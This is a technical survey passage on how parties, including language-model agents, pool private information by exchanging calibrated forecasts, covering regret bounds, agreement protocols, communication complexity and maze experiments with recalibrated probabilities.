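Calibration alone does not guarantee that the agreed forecast is as good as one made from pooled information. A doctor who repeats the model's calibrated forecasts is calibrated too, even if she ignores her own examination. Conversation swap regret penalizes her for the accuracy she loses by ignoring it.

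To define it, choose a class of rules that forecast the outcome from one party's own facts. For each round in which that party speaks, and each bucket of forecasts it may just have received, its regret is

Σ (pₜ − yₜ)² − Σᵥ minₕ Σ (h(xₜ) − yₜ)²

The first sum runs over the n days in the bucket, and the last runs over the days among them when the party forecast v. Here xₜ stands for the party's own facts, and h is any rule in its class. It is called "swap" regret because a different rule may replace each forecast value v. A party has low conversation swap regret if this quantity is at most f(n) in every round and bucket, for some f that grows more slowly than n.

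The identity in the first section explains why low regret implies conversation calibration when the class contains all constant forecasts. On the nᵥ days with forecast v, switching to the average outcome mᵥ would have saved nᵥ(v − mᵥ)². The total of these savings is at most f(n), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Σᵥ nᵥ|v − mᵥ| ≤ √(n f(n))

The left side is the bucket's calibration error, which is at least as large as the distance to calibration. With f(n) = √n and 10,000 days, the regret is at most 100 and the calibration error is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per day.

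A party can achieve low regret much as Converse achieves calibration, by running a separate copy of a learning algorithm for each round and bucket. Here, each copy is a regression method that takes the party's own facts as input, so the model keeps using the laboratory results after its opening forecast.

### The weak-learning condition

Low regret alone does not make Alice and Bob's agreed forecast as good as one based on their pooled information. No rule based on a single coin beats a forecast of ½, so both have zero regret. Their example lacks a connection between the joint rules and the rules each party can use alone.

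*Collaborative Prediction* calls this connection the weak-learning condition. If some joint rule has a squared error at least γ lower than the best constant forecast, then at least one party must have a rule of its own that beats the best constant by at least w(γ), where w is an increasing function that is positive for every positive γ. That party's gain may be much smaller than γ. But the condition must hold for every distribution of facts and outcomes, so it is a property of the classes of rules, not of a particular prior.

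A second example helps distinguish this condition from substitutes. Bob's sensor reads the outcome plus a disturbance that only Alice can see. The outcome and the disturbance are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is the reading minus the disturbance, so a linear joint rule is always right. The table gives the lowest possible squared error per day.

| Facts used | Two coins | Sensor and disturbance |
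|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice's only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bob's only | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The sensor example fails both tests for substitutes. Knowing the disturbance is useless on its own, but it removes an error of 0.125 for someone who also has the reading. Still, Bob can beat a constant forecast using only his own facts, which is enough to start the conversation.

| Disturbance (Alice sees) | Outcome | Reading (Bob sees) | Round 1, Alice | Round 2, Bob | Round 3, Alice |
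|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

On the days when Bob says ½, the outcome is 1 minus the disturbance, so Alice has a perfect rule for those days. Low conversation swap regret means she must do about as well as that rule. The exchange is necessary because, if each party gave only its unaided forecast, both would say ½ on half of the days, and no formula for combining the two numbers could recover the outcome.

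A version of the substitutes condition for classes of rules requires the parties' separate gains over a constant prediction to add up to at least the joint gain. One of them must then gain at least half of the joint gain, so the weak-learning condition holds with w(γ) = γ/2. The converse is false, because linear rules satisfy the weak-learning condition but not the substitutes condition, as the sensor example shows.

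### From low regret to joint accuracy

The protocol needs one change. The parties must talk for exactly K rounds every day, even if they agree sooner. If each conversation stopped at agreement, the final forecasts would come from different rounds on different days, so they could have high regret even if every round had low regret.

The argument has four steps.

1. **Find a round of near-agreement.** Low regret implies conversation calibration, so the earlier limit on widespread disagreement applies. In at least one of the K rounds, the forecasts change by more than ε on at most a fraction of about 1/(Kε²) of the days.
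2. **Combine the two guarantees.** Suppose Alice speaks in that round. Replace Bob's preceding forecasts with the midpoints of their buckets. No single rule of Bob's would have done much better on the days in a bucket, because his own regret is low. Alice's regret is also low within each of these buckets, and on most days her forecast nearly equals his. So no rule of hers would have done much better either.
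3. **Bring in the joint rules.** Within a bucket, the forecast is now a constant. If a joint rule did much better than this constant, the weak-learning condition would give Alice or Bob a rule of their own that also did better. Step 2 excludes this.
4. **Move to the last round.** The parties may not know which round was the one in step 1, but they don't need to, because later rounds cannot raise the squared error by much.

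Step 2 treats nearly equal forecasts as equal. This adds at most 2ε to the regret on days when the forecasts are within ε of each other and at most 1 on other days, for an average of about 2ε + 1/(Kε²). With ε = K^(−1/3), the regret is of order K^(−1/3) per day. Step 3 shows that if the average regret is r, the gap between the parties' squared error and that of the best joint rule is at most 2w⁻¹(r). Bucket widths and the learning algorithms' regret add further terms, which vanish as the number of days grows if K grows slowly.

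*Collaborative Prediction* also proves that this approach requires the weak learning condition. If the condition fails completely, then on some distribution a joint rule beats every constant, but no rule available to either party alone does. Both parties can then announce the best constant forever without regret, as Alice and Bob do with their coins.

Forecasts can match each party's best single rule over all days together and still do worse than a joint rule that uses both parties' information. *Collaborative Prediction* gives an example where this weaker test is not enough even for linear rules.

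### Why linear rules qualify

Suppose each party's rules are weighted sums of its own facts plus a constant, with the weighted sum never larger than C in absolute value. A joint rule adds one rule from each party. The weak-learning condition then holds with

w(γ) = γ²/(16C²)

provided that C is at least ½. The proof takes a few lines. Let z be the outcome minus its average, and suppose that a joint rule h, also measured from that average, beats the best constant by γ. Its gain is 2E[hz] − E[h²], where E denotes an average over the distribution, so E[hz] is at least γ/2. Since h is the sum of Alice's part, Bob's part and a constant, and the constant contributes nothing because z averages zero, one party's part f must satisfy E[fz] ≥ γ/4.

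That party may not want to use f at full strength, because the other party's part may have been cancelling out some of its errors. But it can use a scaled-down version, αf. This beats the best constant by at least

αγ/2 − α²C²

which equals γ²/(16C²) when α = γ/(4C²).

With C = 1, a joint gain of 0.1 guarantees one party a gain of only about 0.0006, but no better power of γ is possible. Suppose that Bob's sensor reads the disturbance plus a tenth of the outcome. His best linear rule removes about 1 percent of the squared error, while a joint linear rule can predict the outcome exactly by subtracting the disturbance from his reading and multiplying the result by ten. As the outcome's share of the reading shrinks, Bob's gain approaches zero. If the weights are unlimited, the joint rule stays perfect, so the condition fails. With a fixed limit on the weights, the joint gain also shrinks, in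 proportion to the square root of Bob's gain.

The two-coin example is consistent with the theorem for linear rules. No weighted sum of the coins beats a constant forecast of ½, so Alice and Bob match the best linear joint rule even though they learn nothing. A class that also allowed products of the two parties' facts would contain a perfect rule for the coins, and the condition fails for such a class. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agreed forecast is about as good as the best rule in the chosen class. If the important information lies in an interaction between the laboratory results and the examination, a forecast that matches the best weighted sum may leave most of that information unused.

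### How many rounds and days

For linear rules, w⁻¹(r) is 4C√r, so a regret of order K^(−1/3) gives a gap of order C·K^(−1/6). This bound applies directly to two Bayesians with a common prior who discuss a single case for K rounds. Whatever the prior, their final expected squared error exceeds that of the best bounded linear rule on their pooled facts by at most this order. Earlier theorems about Bayesian agreement guaranteed accuracy only for special priors. The gap shrinks slowly, however, and ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes a million messages.

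When an adversary chooses the outcomes, the parties must also learn from the record of past days. With K = T^(3/28) rounds a day over T days, *Collaborative Prediction* bounds the average gap by order T^(−1/56), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of facts. Ignoring those factors, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 10⁵⁶ days.

The method for a fixed distribution is less demanding but still impractical. If the parties use m forecast values, their gap on the training sample is at most 2w⁻¹(3/m), and the proof requires a sample of order m⁷ for the result to carry over to new cases. For linear rules with C = 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires m to be about 19,000, so m⁷ is about 10³⁰.

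*Collaborative Prediction* gives no lower bounds that match these rates, so the rates may be far too pessimistic. It reports no experiments, but suggests testing the protocols on systems that combine different kinds of data, such as scans and physicians' notes, because realistic tests with people would be harder.

### Passing predictions through a network

In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) study a network in which each learner shares a prediction only once, rather than many times as in a conversation. Each learner receives the predictions of the learners that feed into it, along with some of the facts. It uses linear regression on these inputs to predict the outcome and passes on only that prediction.

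Suppose Alice and then Bob are the only learners in the sensor example. Alice's regression gives the disturbance no weight, because it is uncorrelated with the outcome, so she always predicts ½. Bob learns nothing from her prediction, and his squared error is 0.125. A third learner who receives Bob's prediction and also sees the disturbance can recover the outcome exactly, by doubling Bob's prediction and subtracting the disturbance. Having every fact appear somewhere along the path is therefore not enough, because some facts have to appear again after other learners have made them useful.

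Kearns and colleagues consider a path of D learners in which every M consecutive learners see all the facts between them. They prove that the last learner's squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most order M/√D. The proof resembles the one for conversations:

- From each learner to the next, the squared error falls by exactly the average squared change in the prediction.
- On a long path, some stretch of M learners must therefore make almost the same predictions.
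- Regression leaves each learner's errors uncorrelated with the facts it sees. Since the predictions in the stretch are almost identical, their errors are almost uncorrelated with all the facts, and only a nearly optimal linear rule has that property.

The argument uses little else about regression, and Kearns and colleagues extend it to learners that use decision trees or neural networks.

Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (September 2026) improved the bound to order M²/D in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*. They noticed that the error is already small halfway along the path, so the second half has less error left to remove and its predictions must change even less from one learner to the next. For M = 10 and an excess error of 0.01, this reduces the required path from a million learners to 10,000, ignoring constants.

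That rate is the best possible in the worst case. Bateni and colleagues construct M facts that resemble their neighbours so closely that each learner can remove only a tiny share of the remaining error. The excess can then stay above a fixed constant for the first M² learners. But the construction has to change with the length of the path, because for any fixed distribution the excess eventually falls exponentially, shrinking by at least a constant factor every M learners. The same worst-case rates hold for yes-or-no outcomes when the learners use logistic regression and pass on log-odds.

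Two parties who take turns also form such a path, with M = 2. If they refit a linear regression in every round on data from a fixed distribution, K rounds bring them within order M²/K of the best linear rule. Ignoring constants, that is 0.04 after 100 rounds, compared with about 0.46 from the K^(−1/6) bound. This setting is much easier than one with an adversary, but the result suggests that ordinary linear learners could pool their information in far fewer rounds than the general theorem guarantees.

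A wide network cannot make up for a lack of depth. For any depth D, Kearns and colleagues construct a distribution on which a linear rule predicts perfectly. If the network has depth at most D and each learner sees only one fact, no learner achieves a squared error below 1/(D + 1) on this distribution. The bound applies even to a hub that receives predictions from many learners who together see every fact.

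Someone who can design the network can do better. According to *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026), a single fixed network can reproduce the best linear rule exactly for every distribution of d facts, even if each learner sees only one fact and receives predictions from two others. The network has depth of order d log d and needs order d² learners, with a very large constant.

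Kearns and colleagues also tested chains and trees of learners on two real datasets. As depth increased, the error quickly approached that of the best linear model. In the trees, a learner's accuracy also correlated strongly with the number of learners in the subtree below it, a pattern that the worst-case theory does not explain.

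## Agreement that does not last

The protocol of Collina and colleagues ends a conversation as soon as two consecutive forecasts nearly match, even if further discussion would change them. In the dialogue that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed, Alice and Bob each say 1/4 twice and then settle on 3/4. Stopping at the first match would end the conversation after round 2 with 1/4, although their pooled information supports 3/4.

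Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study how long it takes to reach an agreement that further discussion cannot change, and how good that agreement is.

### The communication game

In their model, Alice and Bob each make a private observation, and both know the joint distribution of the two observations. They exchange bits, and then Charlie, who hears the exchange but has no observation of his own, chooses an action. All three receive the same utility, which depends on the action and on both observations. Letting Alice or Bob choose the action instead would make little difference, because either could tell Charlie which of m actions to take using only about log₂ m more bits.

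The communication complexity of a game, CC, is the fewest bits in which any protocol can reach a given expected utility, however hard that protocol is to find. Unless stated otherwise, the target utility below is the best possible for someone who knows both observations. In the previous section's two-coin example, CC is 2 because each party can report its coin in one bit.

A protocol of CC bits has at most 2^CC transcripts. Each message narrows down only the speaker's own observation, so the pairs of observations that lead to a given transcript form a "rectangle", which contains every pairing between some set of Alice's observations and some set of Bob's. The protocol therefore divides the pairs into N ≤ 2^CC rectangles, and Charlie takes the same action for every pair in a rectangle.

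### First agreement and lasting agreement

At each step of the agreement protocol that Bedaywi and colleagues analyse, Alice and Bob each announce the action that looks best given everything they know. They reach first agreement when these actions match.

Lasting agreement on an action a requires more. For each party, and for every observation that the party could still have made given the conversation so far,

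expected utility of a ≥ expected utility of every other action

Both parties would then announce action a whatever they had observed, so their messages would carry no information and could not change either party's choice. An approximate version allows action a to be worse than the best action by up to ε.

Crescenzi (2021), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, had already distinguished agreement in the true state from agreement in every possible state. In Crescenzi's example, three people trying to identify a number all answer "I don't know" through infinitely many stages. They agree at every stage, but their answers keep ruling out possibilities, and eventually all three know the number.

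### The edge-of-range game

A game shows how long lasting agreement can take to reach. Alice and Bob each hold a number from 1 to n. The numbers are either equal or next to each other, and Charlie must say which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each pair of neighbours.

If Alice holds 4, Bob holds 3, 4 or 5, with odds of 1 to 1.5 to 1. Their numbers have a 43 percent chance of being equal, so she says "different". If she holds 1, Bob can hold only 1 or 2, so the chance rises to 60 percent and she says "equal". Each message therefore reveals only whether the speaker's number is at an end of the range. If neither number is, both end numbers are ruled out, and Alice and Bob repeat the game on the smaller range.

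Here is the conversation when n = 10 and both hold 4:

| Step | Numbers still possible | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | different | different |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | different | different |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | different | different |
| 4 | 4 to 7 | equal | equal |

At step 4, each learns that the other's number is also at the edge, so it must be 4. If Bob had held 5, he would have said "different" at step 4, and both would have known the numbers differed.

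A protocol that stopped at the first match would end at step 1 with the answer "different". For a long range, that answer is wrong 43 percent of the time. Lasting agreement takes as many steps as the distance from the numbers to the nearer end of the range, which averages about n/4. With n = 1,000, that is about 250 steps and 500 bits, while the parties could send their full numbers in 10 bits each. Even one bit each would be enough, to say whether their number is odd or even, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always odd and the other even.

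Requiring agreement to last for nearly all observations, instead of all of them, would not help much. At most steps, only a small fraction of the possible numbers lie at the edge, so the next message is unlikely to break the agreement. But these small chances add up, and almost every conversation eventually reaches the edge.

### Reconciling this with the bounds on length

Aaronson's bound does not depend on the number of possible observations, but here that number determines how long the parties must talk. The two results are consistent because they concern different quantities.

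Suppose that instead of naming an action, Alice and Bob take turns announcing the probability that their numbers are equal. If n = 1,000 and both hold 400, the first 399 forecasts are all 43 percent. Bob then says 60 percent, and Alice replies with 100 percent. No conversation in this game has more than two changes of forecast.

The squared-error argument limits the number of such changes. For Bayesians with a common prior who keep talking indefinitely, the expected number of rounds in which a forecast differs from the previous one by at least ε is at most

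1/ε²

For ε = 0.1, that is 100 rounds. The argument does not restrict when these rounds occur, so they can come after any number of rounds in which the forecasts match.

Aaronson's limit of 1/(δε²) follows from this total. If the chance of a gap of at least ε were above δ in each of the first 1/(δε²) rounds, the expected number of such gaps would exceed 1/ε², which the total rules out. So in at least one of those rounds, the parties agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson requires only that they agree at some step, and notes that they might nearly agree for a long time and then "disagree violently". Parties who know the prior can choose a good stopping time before they start. In the version that Frongillo and colleagues describe, they calculate the step with the smallest expected squared gap and stop there.

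Parties who are only conversation calibrated have no prior from which to calculate whether their agreement will last. The limit that Collina and colleagues prove applies only to first agreement. If the parties stop there, they also have no record of what they would have said next, so they cannot learn from experience whether their agreements tend to last. If they talked for K rounds every day instead, the same argument would limit the average number of gaps per day to (1 + Kβ)/ε², where β is the allowance for calibration error in each round. This limit grows with K, so it does not cover an endless conversation.

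### How good a lasting agreement is

Even a lasting agreement can be nearly worthless. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 0 to 15, and Charlie must name the remainder when their sum is divided by 16. A correct answer scores 1 if the remainder is 0 and very slightly less otherwise. Whatever number Alice holds, she considers all 16 remainders equally likely, so she says 0 for the slightly higher score. Bob does the same, and neither ever has a reason to change their answer.

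They are right one time in 16. If each sent their number in 4 bits, Charlie would always be right. CC is therefore 8, and the utility of the agreement is

1/16 = 2^(−CC/2)

The same formula holds for larger games of this kind. With numbers from 0 to 1,023, CC is 20 and the agreed answer is right about one time in a thousand. With only the numbers 0 and 1, the game is essentially the two-coin example.

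Bedaywi and colleagues prove that lasting agreement cannot do worse than this if utilities are never negative. Let U be the expected utility of action a at the point where Alice and Bob reach lasting agreement on it. Suppose some other protocol would achieve α from that point by dividing the remaining pairs of observations into N rectangles, and let uⱼ be the part of α that comes from rectangle j.

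1. Whatever Alice has observed, a is at least as good for her as the action that the other protocol takes in rectangle j. Let Aⱼ be the part of U that comes from Alice's observations in that rectangle, combined with any observation of Bob's. Since utilities are never negative, uⱼ is at most Aⱼ. By the same argument for Bob, uⱼ is at most Bⱼ, and so uⱼ ≤ √(AⱼBⱼ).
2. The rectangles cover every pair of observations exactly once, so the products AⱼBⱼ add up to U × U.
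3. If the squares of N numbers add up to U², the numbers themselves add up to at most √N × U. Therefore α ≤ √N × U.

Averaged over all possible conversations, the utility is at least α/√N, which is at least α × 2^(−CC/2). Step 1 needs lasting agreement because, when the parties first agree, *a* only has to look best given what they actually observed.

The guarantee weakens as more parties join. If three parties hold numbers from 0 to 15, and Charlie must name the remainders for the first two numbers and for the last two, the parties immediately agree on an answer that has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

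### Coarsening the observations

Since agreement can be slow or uninformative, Bedaywi and colleagues look for a better way to use a few bits. Trying every short protocol is hopeless. With 1,000 possible observations, Alice has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to use a single bit, because any set of observations could be the one for which she sends a 1. Their algorithm first builds a coarse version of the game:

1. Replace the utility of each action with its average over all pairs of observations.
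2. Look for an action and a rectangle for which these averages are badly wrong, meaning that they misstate the rectangle's contribution to expected utility by more than η.
3. Split Alice's observations into those inside the rectangle and those outside it, and do the same for Bob's. Recalculate the averages separately for each combination of groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds no such rectangle.

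Alice then sends one bit for each split to show which side her observation is on, and Bob does the same. Charlie takes the action with the highest average utility for the pairs that fit those bits. Neither party's message depends on the other's, so there is no back-and-forth.

The number of splits is limited in much the same way as the number of messages in Aaronson's theorem. Each split raises the mean square of the averaged utilities by at least a fixed multiple of η², and that mean square cannot exceed 1. So there are at most on the order of 1/η² splits, however many observations and actions the game has.

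The method suits the edge-of-range game well. The initial averages are furthest off for rectangles such as the one that pairs all of Alice's even numbers with all of Bob's, where the numbers are always equal. An exact search would first split the numbers into odd and even, after which each party would need to send only one bit. Finding the worst rectangle exactly can take too long in general, so the algorithm uses a fast search that is accurate to within a constant factor.

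The general guarantee compares this protocol with the best one that uses N rectangles:

- Moving from the real game to the coarse one costs the best protocol at most η in each rectangle, or Nη in total.
- In the coarse game, no protocol does better than sending all the bits, because utilities there depend on nothing else.
- Acting on those bits earns exactly the same in the real game, because the coarse utilities are averages of the real ones.

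The last point is the reason for averaging. An arbitrary approximation would be reliable only for short protocols, and sending all these bits requires a long one. A finer approximation would need more bits to describe, so the protocol would always be too long for the approximation to be reliable.

The parties can come within s of the best protocol's utility by setting η = s/N and sending on the order of N²/s² bits, or Nm/s² if there are fewer actions than rectangles. These figures do not depend on the number of observations, but the constants are large. For a game with N = 4 and s = 0.1, the proof's limit is about 5,100 bits from each party, even with the more accurate of two search methods. Sending the observation itself takes fewer bits unless there are more than 2⁵¹⁰⁰ possible observations, and the algorithm could never process a table that large. The guarantee is therefore mainly of theoretical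 interest, although the algorithm may stop much earlier, as it does in the edge-of-range game.

### Why short protocols are hard to find

The number of bits grows exponentially with communication complexity. Bedaywi and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm that must find perfect protocols cannot avoid some exponential growth unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

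The proof generalises the edge-of-range game from a line of numbers to any network of points. Alice and Bob each receive a point, and their points are either the same or directly connected. If each point has a colour and connected points never share one, Alice can send her point's colour and Bob can reply whether his matches. On a line, odd and even numbers serve as the two colours.

Conversely, any perfect protocol of b bits gives a valid colouring with at most 2^b colours, and finding colourings with few colours is hard. If a network can be coloured with 32 colours, 6 bits are enough for a perfect protocol, 5 for the colour and 1 for the reply. But finding a colouring of such a network with even 600 million colours is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always find a protocol of 29 bits or fewer. In general, no efficient algorithm can always find a protocol shorter than roughly 2^(CC−2)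 bits.

This result concerns perfect utility, while the coarsening protocol allows a small loss. It also depends on Alice's and Bob's observations being correlated, and the exponential growth may be avoidable when they are independent.

### What the protocol needs to know

The coarsening algorithm takes as input a table of the probability of every pair of observations and the utility of every action for each pair. Nobody could write down this table for real patients, let alone estimate it from records. Calibrated parties need neither the table nor a fixed distribution.

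The coarsening protocol also covers games in which agreement fails. Any game that satisfies the weak-learning condition or the substitutes condition has a short protocol that comes close to the best utility, but a game can have such a protocol without satisfying either condition. For example, the two-coin game satisfies neither, yet exchanging two bits solves it. The guarantee in *Collaborative Prediction* is relative to the best rule in a chosen class, while the coarsening protocol's guarantee is relative to the best possible use of both observations.

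The messages would be another obstacle for a doctor. She would have to report whether her patient belongs to each of a list of sets that an algorithm chose. Those sets need not correspond to any medical category, whereas a forecast or a recommended treatment is meaningful on its own.

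## Language-model agents exchanging probabilities about a maze

Language models are convenient for testing this theory because they can state a probability on request and repeat a conversation hundreds of times. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Mirah Shi, Marcel Hussing and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the agreement theorems, had two agents navigate mazes when each could see only half of the cells. The agents told each other either which move they preferred or how likely each move was to be correct. Pretrained models' probabilities were mostly no more useful than naming a preferred move, but recalibrating them on past conversations made them much more useful.

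### What a choice of action leaves out

Shi and colleagues begin with a small model, called chained parities, that they can solve exactly. Toss three fair coins and record each as +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees the second, b₂. One of two actions, A or B, is correct, and the probability that it is A is

½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

At first Alice can use only the term with b₁, because the other two depend on Bob's coin, b₂, and average to zero for her. If b₁ = +1, she says 0.70. Bob infers b₁ from her forecast, combines it with his own coin, and says 0.85 or 0.55. Alice infers b₂ from his reply, which lets her use her other coin.

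| b₂ | b₃ | Round 1, Alice | Round 2, Bob | Round 3, Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If b₁ = −1, every forecast is 1 minus the one in the table.

Each round adds one more coin to the forecast, so the third forecast is the probability given all three. The expected squared error falls by the square of each round's weight, from 0.25 before the conversation to 0.21, 0.1875 and then 0.1775, the minimum for someone who sees every coin. The same method works for K coins and K rounds, as long as no two combinations of signs so far give the same forecast, because the listener has to recover every sign from that one number.

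Now suppose Alice and Bob say only "A" or "B". If b₁ = +1, Alice says "A". Bob puts the probability of A at 0.85 or 0.55, depending on his coin, so he says "A" either way. Alice learns nothing from this and repeats "A". However long they continue, their choice depends only on the first coin. B is the better choice in the last row of the table, so their decision differs from the full-information one with probability 1/4. They still agree by round 2, well within the bound for exchanged actions.

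The loss in accuracy is small because A is still correct 45 percent of the time in that row. Alice and Bob choose correctly in 70 percent of cases, compared with 72.5 percent if they exchange probabilities. A two-coin example in the paper's appendix shows that the loss can be much larger. In that example, A is correct unless both coins show 0. That combination has probability 0.22, and the other three have probability 0.26 each. A person whose coin shows 0 still gives A a 54 percent chance, so both parties always say "A" and are right 78 percent of the time. If Alice gave her probability instead, 0.54 or 1, Bob would know her coin and could always choose correctly.

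Exchanging probabilities helps in the three-coin model because Alice's first coin is informative on its own. If only the middle term remained, the model would be a noisy version of the earlier two-coin game, and both parties would say ½ forever.

### Distorted reports

So far Alice and Bob report exactly what they believe. Shi and colleagues then add the two distortions described earlier, over- or underconfidence and a pull towards the previous speaker. Let p be the probability the speaker would give without distortion, and q the forecast the speaker has just received. The speaker reports r, where

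r − ½ = c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½)

Reports are overconfident if c is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. A positive λ shifts reports towards the side the previous speaker favoured. Round 1 has no previous speaker, so only c matters.

A distorted message can be worse than none if the listener doesn't know about the distortion. Suppose Alice has conveyed that b₁ = +1, and Bob is underconfident, with c = ½ and λ = 0. He reports 0.675 when he believes 0.85, and 0.525 when he believes 0.55. Alice expects to hear 0.85 or 0.55, so she interprets each report as the nearer of the two, which is 0.55 in both cases. She is therefore wrong about his coin half the time, and her expected squared error is 0.0225 higher than if she had ignored his reply and stayed at 0.70.

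As in the earlier sepsis example, a corrector trained on past conversations can replace Bob's 0.675 with 0.85 before Alice sees it. If the only distortion is over- or underconfidence, Bob's report is the only input the corrector needs.

With a pull towards the previous speaker, it may need the previous forecast too. Suppose c = λ = ½, so that Alice reports the midpoint between her own belief and Bob's forecast. In round 3 she says 0.50 when she believes 0.45 and Bob has said 0.55, but also when she believes 0.55 and Bob has said 0.45. A corrector that sees only her report has to leave it at 0.50. One that also sees Bob's forecast can tell the two cases apart, because the formula can be solved for her belief:

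p = ½ + [(r − ½) − λ(q − ½)]/c

The paper's recalibration theorem states that in the chained-parity model, for any positive c and any λ, the probability that A is correct given both r and q is exactly p. The corrector doesn't need c or λ as inputs. It estimates how often A was correct after each pair of reports, and with enough data it restores the forecasts in the table.

For real agents, Shi and colleagues work one round at a time. They collect an agent's raw forecasts on cases with known answers and train a small neural network to predict the answer from the raw forecast and the corrected forecast the agent had just received. They pass the network's output to the other agent, collect its replies and train another network for the next round. This aims at conversation calibration, since it makes each message reliable given the one before it.

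### The maze task

The mazes come from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 language models. In the paper's version, two agents talk freely for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move. Only about a third of the models did significantly worse when working alone from two half-maps instead of one full map. But nearly all did worse when they had to talk to a copy of themselves, so the difficulty seems to lie mainly in the conversation. In one exchange, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and the other Grok 3 agent read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither exposed the mix-up.

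Shi and colleagues avoid such problems by fixing the format of the messages. Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30 percent of the cells are walls. The start is in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and there is a single correct path. The two agents each see a random half of the cells, and together they see the whole maze. They exchange messages for four rounds, make one move, and start a new conversation about the next. In the theory's terms, each move is a day with four possible outcomes (down, right, up and left).

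An attempt succeeds only if the agents complete the path, and one wrong move ends it. Since the path has at least ten moves, even a low error rate per move causes many failures. If agents were right on 95 percent of moves and their errors were independent, they would finish only about 60 percent of ten-move mazes.

### Networks trained for the task

The first experiments use small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, trained only to predict the next move. Each round uses a new network, trained from scratch, that receives one agent's half of the maze and the previous network's message. Any improvement between rounds therefore has to come through the messages.

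When the networks passed on probabilities, the share of mazes they solved rose steadily over the four rounds. When they passed on only a chosen move, it stagnated. The paper's appendix gives two moves on which both agents were unsure at first. These are the probabilities for the correct move:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First maze (right) | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
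| Second maze (down) | 0.395 | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.991 |

In the second maze, the first agent initially preferred to go right, which was wrong, and the other agent's reply corrected it. On all the other moves in these two mazes, two rounds were enough because one agent could already tell which move was correct.

Shi and colleagues then distorted the networks' probabilities with the formula above. The success rate fell sharply and kept falling from round to round, both with distorted confidence alone and with the added pull towards the previous message. Correcting each message on its own recovered much of the loss from distorted confidence. In theory it should have recovered all of the loss, but the corrections were imperfect and their errors accumulated over the conversation. With both distortions present, correcting on the pair of messages restored nearly all of the original performance. This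 is good evidence that the method works when the distortion has the assumed form, but a pretrained model's distortion may not have that form.

### Pretrained language models

For the main experiments, Shi and colleagues used four OpenAI models: GPT-5, the older GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. The prompt gave the model its half of the maze, the moves so far and the other agent's latest message. The model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) before answering, though the prompt also told it to hurry. Its message took one of three forms:

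- the move it chose;
- stated probabilities, meaning the four numbers it wrote down when asked how likely each move was to be correct;
- sampled probabilities, for which the researchers ran the same prompt ten times and counted how often the model chose each move.

Exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging moves, or worse, for GPT-5 and both GPT-5.4 models, and slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. The extra detail in four probabilities therefore helped little as long as they were unreliable.

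For all four models, recalibration at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, compared with raw stated probabilities. It also significantly reduced the calibration error, measured for each message given the one before it. The researchers trained the correctors on 100 mazes and tested them on 30 others, with ten attempts at each.

A success rate can double and still be low. The success rates appear as bars in a chart, with 90 percent confidence intervals. Even after recalibration, the language models did far worse than the small networks trained on mazes. Recalibration can't add information about a maze that the messages lack, and the receiving model may still reason badly about the probabilities it gets.

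Every attempt also used the same small set of 30 mazes. The intervals seem to reflect mainly how much results vary when a model repeats a maze. Another 30 mazes could give noticeably different success rates. If a model always solved 40 percent of mazes and always failed on the rest, the choice of mazes alone would give a 90 percent margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Comparisons between types of message are more reliable than the rates, because every type was tested on the same mazes.

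Language-model agents can be poorly calibrated on tasks other than mazes. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), before hearing from one another, agents judged whether statements were true. Their average confidence was higher than their accuracy in all four of the study's scenarios, although the researchers had chosen statements likely to cause disagreement.

### What the correctors learned

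The doubling may also have a less interesting explanation. The start is in the top left and the goal is in the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97 percent of the time. A corrector could raise the success rate just by learning to assign lower probabilities to "up" and "left".

Shi and colleagues tested this with a crude rule. Whenever a model's most likely move was up or left, they replaced its message with a 50 percent chance each for down and right, and left other messages unchanged. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correctors, so most of that model's gain may come from a base rate unrelated to conversation. For GPT-5, the correctors did slightly better than the rule after several rounds. The evidence that recalibrated probabilities carried information about individual mazes therefore comes mostly from this small difference for GPT-5.

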